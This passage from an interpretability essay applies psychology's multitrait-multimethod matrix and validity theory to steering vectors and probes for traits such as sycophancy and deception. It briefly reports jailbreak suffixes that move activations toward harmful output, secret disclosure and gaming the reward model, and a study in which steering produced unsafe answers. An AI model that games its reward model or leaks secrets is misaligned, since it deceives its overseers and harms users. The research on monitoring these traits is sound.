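The valence component may also affect what the directions detect. The study tested jailbreaks that append apparently meaningless tokens to a harmful request. Just before the model responded, its activations had moved towards the bad end of several concepts, including generating harmful content, disclosing secrets and gaming the model that scores responses during training. The attack is meant to produce the first, but the other two have no obvious connection with most of the requests, so a component shared by all three could explain why they moved together. According to the study, a high score on one concept may come from a correlated direction.

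*The Assistant Axis* finds a similar component without pairing each trait with an opposite. The researchers told three large chat models to act out each of 240 traits, averaged the activations over the responses for each trait, and subtracted the average over all the traits. The first principal component of the resulting vectors runs from conscientious, methodical and calm to flippant, mercurial and bitter.

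They interpret this component as similarity to the model's default character, the helpful assistant. When they repeated the analysis with 275 roles instead of traits, the default character lay almost at one end of the first component but well inside the range on the others. The difference between the default character and the average role also gave a direction close to this component. In Qwen 3 32B, the traits at the far end of that direction included enigmatic, subversive and dramatic, of which only subversive is clearly a fault. Steering strongly away from the assistant often produced a mystical, theatrical style, so part of the component may reflect style rather than good or bad conduct.

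The researchers also gave the responses for the roles to the base version of Gemma 2 27B, which had no training as an assistant, and found nearly the same components. They conclude that the components probably come from the original training text. But the base model read responses written by the chat model, so the similarity could come from the responses themselves. Giving the base model text written by people would be a better test.

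A third approach starts from the model's own choices instead of a list of traits. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) gave two models pairs of tasks and recorded which task they chose. From these choices they estimated how much each model preferred each of 6,000 tasks, and trained a linear probe to predict the preferences from the activations. They call the direction given by the probe's weights a preference vector. In Gemma-3-27B, adding this vector to the tokens of one task and subtracting it from the tokens of the other changed how often the model chose the first task from about 1% to about 99%.

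The preference vector also separated true statements from false ones, although the probe was trained only on preferences. If the scores are normally distributed, a true statement would score higher than a false one about 91% of the time in Gemma and 82% in Qwen-3.5-122B. Gilg and colleagues take this as a sign that the vector generalises to valence.

However, the vector seems to follow what the current character prefers, not simply what developers approve of. With the default character, harmful responses scored 4.52 points lower than harmless ones in Gemma. When a prompt told the model to be evil, they scored 1.15 points higher. A probe trained on a separate text-embedding model, which could reflect only the content of the conversation, still scored harmful responses lower.

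### Rival readings of the component

Psychologists have long had trouble interpreting components like these. In 1920 Edward Thorndike found that army officers' ratings of their men's physique, intelligence, leadership and character all correlated with each other. He thought the correlations were too high and too even to reflect the men's real qualities. An officer's general impression of a man seemed to influence every specific rating, which Thorndike called the halo effect.

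The psychologist Philip Vernon tried to measure such a component in tests of mechanical and electrical knowledge that had verbal and pictorial versions. He attributed 61% of the variance to a general factor, 21.5% to the form of the test and 11.5% to its content. In the additive model, these are the general, method and trait shares. After correction for unreliability, the average of the two baseline correlations, .45 and .49, matches the general share.

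Campbell and Fiske thought the 61% could not be interpreted without more independent traits and more different methods, for the same reason they could not explain the baseline. They treated the other two figures as minimum estimates because the 21.5% covers only what verbal and pictorial items don't have in common, and the 11.5% leaves out knowledge that is useful in both subjects.

The good-versus-bad component has at least three possible explanations. One is that the traits themselves overlap. Cruelty and exploitation both involve disregard for other people, so accurate directions for them should share a component.

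Another possible explanation is that the shared component comes from the extraction method. Most contrasts in these studies set approved behaviour against disapproved behaviour, and the texts may differ in more than the named trait. A language model that writes a story about a liar may also make him cold and careless, which would be a halo effect in the writer. The choice of contrast can also introduce valence directly. *From Stories to Features* gives the example of computing a direction for calm against the average of many other emotions, most of them negative, which largely produces a direction for positive feeling. Using a specific opposite avoids that problem, but a contrast such as honesty versus deception still compares good with bad.

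The component could also be a general representation in the model under study, such as one of whether the current behaviour is acceptable or suits the character the model is playing. It would then appear in directions for traits that have nothing else in common, and the halo effect would be in the model under study instead of the model that wrote the texts.

A matrix could help to distinguish these explanations, because they predict different patterns:

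| Pattern in the matrix | Real overlap | Extraction method | General stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved and disapproved traits have opposite signs | Yes | Yes, if the contrasts set good against bad | Yes |
| The component survives unlike writers and kinds of text | Yes | No, unless the new texts repeat the same contrast | Yes |
| It survives when only the named trait differs between the texts | Yes | No | Yes |
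| It is about as large for unrelated traits as for related ones | No | Possibly | Yes |
| It changes when the model plays a villain | No | Unclear | Yes, if the stance depends on the character |

Opposite signs alone therefore rule out only a component that comes entirely from the prompt format. The Big Five and the 1,036 concepts both show opposite signs, which is consistent with all three explanations.

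Comparing dissimilar sources of text is more informative. The Amazon reviews differ from the synthetic stories in author, purpose and subject, so the remaining cosine of 0.3 suggests that the stories' writers did not create the whole component, though it doesn't show how much they did create. However, the researchers put the reviews into the same conversation format as the stories, and the contrast between five-star and one-star reviews is again between good and bad.

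A better test of the extraction method would hold other conduct fixed. For deception, researchers could compare a kind liar with a kind truth-teller, and a cruel liar with a cruel truth-teller. If the deception direction still had a high cosine similarity with a cruelty direction built in the same balanced way, a writer's habit of giving liars other faults could not explain the similarity.

Thorndike's remark about evenness helps to separate real overlap between traits from a general stance. In Llama, the ten cosines for the Big Five range from 0.03 for extraversion and agreeableness to 0.47 for openness and extraversion, even after reversing neuroticism. A single stance that affected every trait equally would not produce such uneven values. In Qwen3.5-27B, the cosines range from 0.29 to 0.63, which is more compatible with such a stance. Neither set is conclusive, because both come from a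 single method.

In Llama, Li and colleagues found that the directions for conscientiousness and agreeableness, two traits developers approve of, pointed slightly away from refusal. Their average cosines with a refusal direction were −0.164 and −0.105, while neuroticism had +0.079. Although these cosines are small, steering towards high conscientiousness and high agreeableness together led the model to give unsafe responses to about 82% of harmful requests. With a system prompt describing the same personality, the rate was about 4%. These results count against the version of the stance explanation in which the positive end of the component represents what developers approve of, because directions for approved traits should then also point towards refusing harmful requests. In this model, the approved traits may share something closer to eagerness to help than to good behaviour.

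The results for the evil character suggest another test of whether the model's stance depends on the character it plays. A direction based on stories compares good and bad behaviour that the model reads about as the default assistant, while a direction based on role-play compares a character who enjoys being evil with one who enjoys being kind. If the model represents each character's conduct as desirable while playing that character, the subtraction would cancel part of the valence component, which should then be smaller in role-play directions than in story directions for the same traits. Researchers could also compute the cosine between the preference vector and the leading component of the trait directions in the same model.

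The public stories behind *From Stories to Features* provide some of the necessary texts, combining every concept with two writers, ten genres and five languages. The study reports how well directions for one concept agree across writers and how similar different concepts are when all the stories are pooled. Comparing the warmth direction from one writer's stories with the directions for every other concept from the second writer's stories would fill the different-trait, different-method cells. Computing a separate leading component for each writer would show whether valence depends on who wrote the stories.

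## Objections to judging directions by their agreement

A multitrait-multimethod matrix is informative only if agreement between directions is evidence about what they capture. Critics can object that directions may capture the same trait even if they disagree, and that directions in agreement may all capture the wrong trait.

### Unlike vectors can do the same work

A model computes a score, called a logit, for each possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities. When researchers steer with a small push $\alpha v$, the logits change by approximately $\alpha J v$. Here $J$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of how much each logit changes when each coordinate of the activation changes slightly. If adding some vector $n$ has no effect on the logits, then $Jn = 0$ and

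$$J(v + n) = Jv.$$

So $v$ and $v + n$ steer the model identically, although they can point in very different directions. If $n$ is perpendicular to $v$ and three times as long, the cosine between $v$ and $v + n$ is $1/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.32$. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* concludes that steering vectors are non-identifiable, meaning that a vector cannot be recovered from its effects. A low cosine between two sycophancy vectors would then be no evidence that they have different effects.

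The algebra is sound, but its importance depends on how many such vectors $n$ a real model has. Vocabularies contain more tokens than activation spaces have dimensions, so the shape of $J$ doesn't guarantee that any exist. The study estimates the number indirectly, by counting the directions along which activations vary noticeably over 200 prompts (57 to 63 out of 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) and treating the rest as having no effect. But a direction along which activations rarely vary could still have a large effect when added. The study states that it did not verify that $J$ maps these directions to zero.

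The study's own logit measurements suggest that most directions do affect the model's output. The study added a random perpendicular vector of the same length to each steering vector. This addition moved the logits 85 to 105% as far as the steering vector had in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and 54 to 84% as far in Llama, where 0% would mean the added vector had no effect.

The study emphasises that adding a perpendicular vector to the steering vector moves the logits only 0.47 to 0.73 times as far as replacing the steering vector with a random one. But replacement is a bigger change, because two perpendicular vectors of equal length differ by a vector $\sqrt 2$ times as long. If the logits responded equally to every direction, the ratio would be $1/\sqrt 2 \approx 0.71$. The ratios in Qwen are close to this value, at 0.67 to 0.73.

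A comparison of two extraction methods bears more directly on the matrix. For five traits in both models, the study steered with a difference in means and with a principal component from the same prompts. The cosines between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32. Classifiers then scored the steered texts for the trait. The difference between the two sets of scores was small, with a Cohen's $d$ (the difference in averages divided by the standard deviation) below 0.27 in every case.

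However, two vectors that hardly steer would also give similar scores. Suppose unsteered texts have an average formality of 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Two vectors that raise the average to 0.80 and 0.77 differ by $d = 0.15$, and so do two vectors that leave it at 0.51 and 0.48. The study plots scores at several strengths, including zero, for the difference in means but not for the principal component, and its trait comparisons include no random vector. In sentiment in Llama, the most striking case according to the study, the cosine between the two vectors is −0.54. If the difference in means made texts more positive, part of the principal component pushed the other way and the rest would have had to make up for it, so a simpler explanation would be that both vectors are weak.

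*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* shows why a random control matters. It steered three models towards "unknown", a direction extracted from questions that the models failed to answer correctly. Among wrong answers that a model gave inconsistently, steering raised the share of abstentions by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points, compared with 7, 9 and 1 for random directions with the same side effect on neutral text. But among questions that a model got wrong at first and right in at least one of five further attempts, steering towards "unknown" corrected 11, 3 and 3% of the answers, and random directions corrected 6, 6 and 9%. A researcher who looked only at corrected answers would miss the effect on abstentions and conclude that the "unknown" vector was equivalent to a random one.

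The best reply to the objection is to compare scores and effects as well as geometry. The covariance-weighted cosine already ignores directions along which the texts don't vary. For small pushes, an analogous cosine ignores directions that don't affect the logits:

$$\cos_J(u, v) = \frac{(Ju) \cdot (Jv)}{\lVert Ju \rVert \, \lVert Jv \rVert}.$$

Adding $n$ to either vector does not change this value. Researchers would average it over many texts and check that both vectors have more effect than random vectors.

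Agreement in scores and agreement in effects can differ, because the best direction for detecting a concept is often not the best for steering. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* tested a range of directions of the form

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-),$$

where $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within the two classes. A small $\lambda$ gives something like a probe, and a very large one gives the difference in means. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, against 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means. Steering worked best closer to the difference in means in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The best truthfulness probe had only 21 to 64% of the steering effect of the difference in means at the same side effect, whereas the best sentiment probe steered about as well. Researchers who want to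 monitor a model therefore need a matrix of scores, and those who want to steer it need a matrix of effects.

The objection defeats any verdict based on plain cosines alone. It also weakens the claim to have found *the* sycophancy direction, because if several vectors have the same effects, the evidence supports calling each of them a sycophancy direction.

### Methods can agree on the wrong thing

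A stereotype that always accompanies the trait, such as a writing model's habit of making sycophants gush, can produce agreement between methods. Suppose that sycophants gush in every source of text, so that the sycophancy direction from method $b$ is

$$v_b = s + c + m_b,$$

where $s$ is sycophancy, $c$ is the gushing tone and $m_b$ is specific to the method. If these parts are perpendicular and account for 20%, 40% and 40% of the squared length, any two methods have a cosine of .60. Two thirds of that agreement is about tone. More methods of the same kind would give the same .60.

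In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) found consistent results that depended on a shared procedure. They audited 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters and asked, among other things, whether larger models are easier to steer towards concepts such as Paris. They first used a common procedure, with a fixed layer, a fixed multiple of each raw vector, and the probability of a target word as the outcome. The steering effect grew steadily with size across the Qwen3 models up to 14 billion parameters.

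But the same multiple pushed some models harder than others, because the vector's length varied from 12 to 27% of the activation's length. Wu and colleagues then matched the pushes across models, chose the layer and strength on separate concepts, and measured how much the target gained relative to a control such as Tokyo. The trend was no longer significant, and correcting any one of the three choices was enough to make it non-significant. The corrected estimate was still an increase of 0.31 per doubling in model size, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to 0.73, and they say a moderate increase remains possible.

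When Wu and colleagues ranked neurons by linear correlation with a number's size, they found only neurons whose activity steadily rose or fell as the number grew. A criterion that didn't require this pattern also found neurons in every model that responded most to numbers in the middle of the range. Repeating the linear analysis on more models would have led to the same mistake, because the ranking would have excluded these neurons each time.

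These confounds come from how researchers measured effects and selected neurons, so the audit doesn't show that any concept direction is mislabeled. Researchers should still apply the same remedy to directions, by changing whatever they suspect of confounding a result and checking whether the result holds.

Researchers can add to the matrix a method that lacks the confound and a trait that includes it. In the example of the gushing sycophants, the new method could use texts in which people flatter in a dry, restrained tone. If sycophancy again makes up 20% of the squared length, the direction from these texts has a cosine of only .20 with the original sycophancy directions. The new trait could be gushing, extracted from enthusiastic texts that flatter nobody. If tone makes up 60% of the gushing direction, its cosine with the original directions is $\sqrt{.40 \times .60} \approx .49$. The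 original directions then agree more with gushing than with restrained sycophancy, so they fail Campbell and Fiske's second criterion.

Wu and colleagues used a similar control. They computed a Paris direction by subtracting neutral sentences from sentences about Paris, so it could have captured famous cities in general. To pass, the Paris direction had to make Paris more likely relative to Tokyo, the Tokyo direction had to do the opposite, and random directions had to do neither. Across the five Qwen3 models, 71% to 100% of the 24 concepts passed such tests. This control would rule out a direction for famous cities, but it might not rule out a direction for France.

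Researchers can use this remedy only for confounds they have thought of and can separate from the trait. Separating test format from evaluation awareness is easy in principle, as Noël's word-count control suggests, because real users can also ask multiple-choice questions. Separating sycophancy from approval of the user is much harder, because behavior without approval would hardly count as sycophancy. The objection therefore still applies to treating high agreement as proof that a direction is correctly named. If every method shares a confound and no other trait in the matrix carries it, researchers can't use the matrix to tell the confound from the trait.

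### A concept may not be one direction

Suppose a model represents increasing flattery along a half-circle in two dimensions, with neutral texts at $(1, 0)$, mildly flattering texts at $(0, 1)$ and extremely flattering texts at $(-1, 0)$. One method subtracts the neutral point from the mild one and gets $(-1, 1)$. Another subtracts the mild point from the extreme one and gets $(-1, -1)$. These directions are perpendicular, although both methods used points on the same curve. The same can happen if a concept spans a plane and each method returns only one vector from it.

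In *Beyond Linear Concepts*, Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026) looked for concepts without assuming that they are directions. They took activations for 100,000 tokens at each layer of nine language models, compressed them to 50 dimensions with a nonlinear technique, and looked for dense clusters. They treated each cluster as a concept, and each token has a degree of membership in it.

They compare two sets of clusters by checking whether they group the same pairs of tokens together. If $m_P(i,j)$ is the similarity between the memberships of tokens $i$ and $j$ in clustering $P$, and $m_Q(i,j)$ is the same for clustering $Q$, the alignment score is

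$$A(P, Q) = 1 - \underset{i<j}{\text{average}}\; \lvert m_P(i,j) - m_Q(i,j) \rvert.$$

This is a generalised Rand index, a standard measure of agreement between two ways of grouping the same items. The two groupings don't need to share axes, so the index can compare layers or models of different widths.

The results only weakly support the idea that traits such as sycophancy are curved. In the median case, the clusters covered 45% of the tokens and left the rest as noise. Many clusters reflected syntax rather than meaning, including 45% of those in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 53% in Qwen3-8B. Specht and colleagues also checked whether each layer's most similar layer was next to it. This was true for 99.7% of layers with their score, but also for 98.3% with a linear measure, although their score separated neighbours from other layers more sharply. They compared layers, models and training stages,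 not extraction methods for a named trait.

Researchers could use the same score in a multitrait-multimethod matrix by having each method sort the same texts, but it would need a baseline. Two unrelated clusterings that each divide the texts into 20 equal groups would still score about .905, because the chance that a pair of texts is together in one clustering and apart in the other is $2 \times .05 \times .95 = .095$.

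Subspace overlap is a more direct replacement for the cosine. Each method returns $k$ perpendicular vectors of length 1 instead of a single direction, for example the first $k$ principal components of the differences between matched texts. If one method's vectors are $u_1, \dots, u_k$ and the other's are $v_1, \dots, v_k$, then

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} (u_i \cdot v_j)^2.$$

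The overlap is 1 if the two subspaces are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. With $k = 1$, it is the squared cosine. In the half-circle example, two methods that each recovered the whole plane would have an overlap of 1, even though the single directions have a cosine of 0. Each method would need texts from enough of the curve, because a contrast between two points gives only one direction.

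Larger subspaces overlap more by chance. The expected overlap between two random $k$-dimensional subspaces of a $d$-dimensional space is $k/d$. If activations effectively vary along only 200 dimensions, random 50-dimensional subspaces within them have an expected overlap of .25. A general component raises the overlap further. If every subspace contains it, every pair overlaps by at least $1/k$, whatever the traits. Researchers should therefore use the same $k$ throughout and compare same-trait overlap with different-trait overlap, as they would with cosines between single directions. The overlap measure also squares cosines, which discards their signs, so subspaces for honesty and deception could coincide.

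Replacing cosines with overlap may support the claim that the network represents a concept, but it doesn't show that a single direction represents it. If two sycophancy vectors are perpendicular and their scores are uncorrelated, neither should be called the sycophancy direction, even if both lie in a sycophancy plane. A monitor that used only one of them would miss what the other detects.

### One network is not a population of people

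In a matrix for one network, texts take the place of people. But differences between texts are more like changes in one person's state than differences between people, and the two kinds of variation can produce different matrices. In *EviDial*, for instance, different symptoms measured by the same protocol no longer correlated positively on average after each participant's mean was subtracted. A matrix computed across texts can therefore help to show when a network is being sycophantic, but researchers would need scores from many networks to show that one is more sycophantic than another.

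A deeper problem is that the matrix contains only correlations. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, hold that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. On this account, a mercury thermometer measures temperature because heat makes the mercury expand, and it would still measure temperature if no other thermometer existed.

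If Borsboom and colleagues are right, a sycophancy direction is valid only if sycophancy exists in the network and changes in it change the score. Two sycophancy scores could correlate for another reason, such as a gushing tone that raises both. So even a perfect multitrait-multimethod matrix would not establish validity in their sense.

An older view gives correlations a larger role. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, argue that a theoretical concept gets its meaning from the laws in which it occurs. They call the system of laws a nomological network. Some laws connect concepts with each other, but at least some must connect concepts with observations.

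In their example, test scores correlate .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they learn they have failed an exam. The test might measure anxiety or academic ambition. In further studies, the scores correlate .45 with other students' ratings of tenseness and .68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. These results fit a theory of anxiety and make it unlikely that the test measures ambition.

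From this point of view, a multitrait-multimethod matrix tests some of a theory's predictions. A theory of sycophancy would also predict that the score rises when a user gives an opinion before asking a question, but not when the question is merely longer. Two methods could measure the same thing even without a direct comparison between them. Physicists use different procedures to measure the temperature of the sun and of a gas in a room, but their theory connects both procedures to the same quantity.

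Cronbach and Meehl add that researchers must accept substantially the same nomological network before they can agree on a test's validity. If one researcher counts only physical attacks as aggressiveness and another also counts repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second researcher that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it doesn't. Researchers who disagree about whether sycophancy means flattery or agreement with false claims would have the same problem.

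In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) prefers this view to the causal one for language models. He finds it unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning instead of merely behaving as if it did. Borsboom objects that relations to other concepts rarely pin down a psychological term. Freiesleben replies that psychologists struggle to test the same people on many concepts, but running another benchmark on the same model is easy. But easier testing may not be enough. Schimmack writes in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify validity with nomological networks, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

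Defenders of the causal account could reply that researchers can look inside a network and find the attribute there. Freiesleben considers this reply but thinks the evidence is still fragmentary and mostly about narrow topics such as Paris, the Golden Gate Bridge or addition. Citing a sycophancy direction as better evidence would be circular, because its validity is in question.

Researchers can at least intervene on activations, which psychologists can't do with people's traits. Cronbach and Meehl recommended experiments within one person when differences between people are hard to assess. To test the theory that people remember unfinished tasks better when they care about them, an experimenter could use instructions to make a person care about some tasks and not others, then check whether memory for the unfinished ones changes. Similarly, researchers can use prompts or training to make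 one network more sycophantic and see whether its score rises.

Borsboom and colleagues require sycophancy to affect the score, which ordinary steering does not test. Adding $\alpha v$ to an activation raises its score on $v$ by $\alpha \lVert v \rVert$, by definition, and the experiment then measures whether behaviour changes. This can show that the direction affects behaviour.

A better experiment would combine two methods. Researchers could steer at one layer with $u$, a sycophancy vector from role-play, and measure the change in the score on $v$, a sycophancy direction from letters, at a later layer. Part of the change would be automatic, because the residual stream carries the push forward:

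$$\text{computed change} = \text{total change} - \alpha\,\frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}.$$

The remainder is the network's response to the steering. Repeating this with vectors for evil and kindness, and with random directions, would give a causal version of the matrix. If the vectors are named correctly, steering with the role-play vector for sycophancy should raise the letter-based sycophancy score more than steering with the role-play vector for evil does.

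Agreement between two directions wouldn't prove that the network has an attribute of sycophancy, because both could capture a gushing tone. But the matrix is still useful if Borsboom and colleagues are right about validity. If one attribute causes two scores, the scores should normally correlate. Cronbach and Meehl note an exception, in which a second attribute raises one score and lowers the other. Unless researchers can find such an attribute, low agreement counts against the claim that sycophancy causes both scores.
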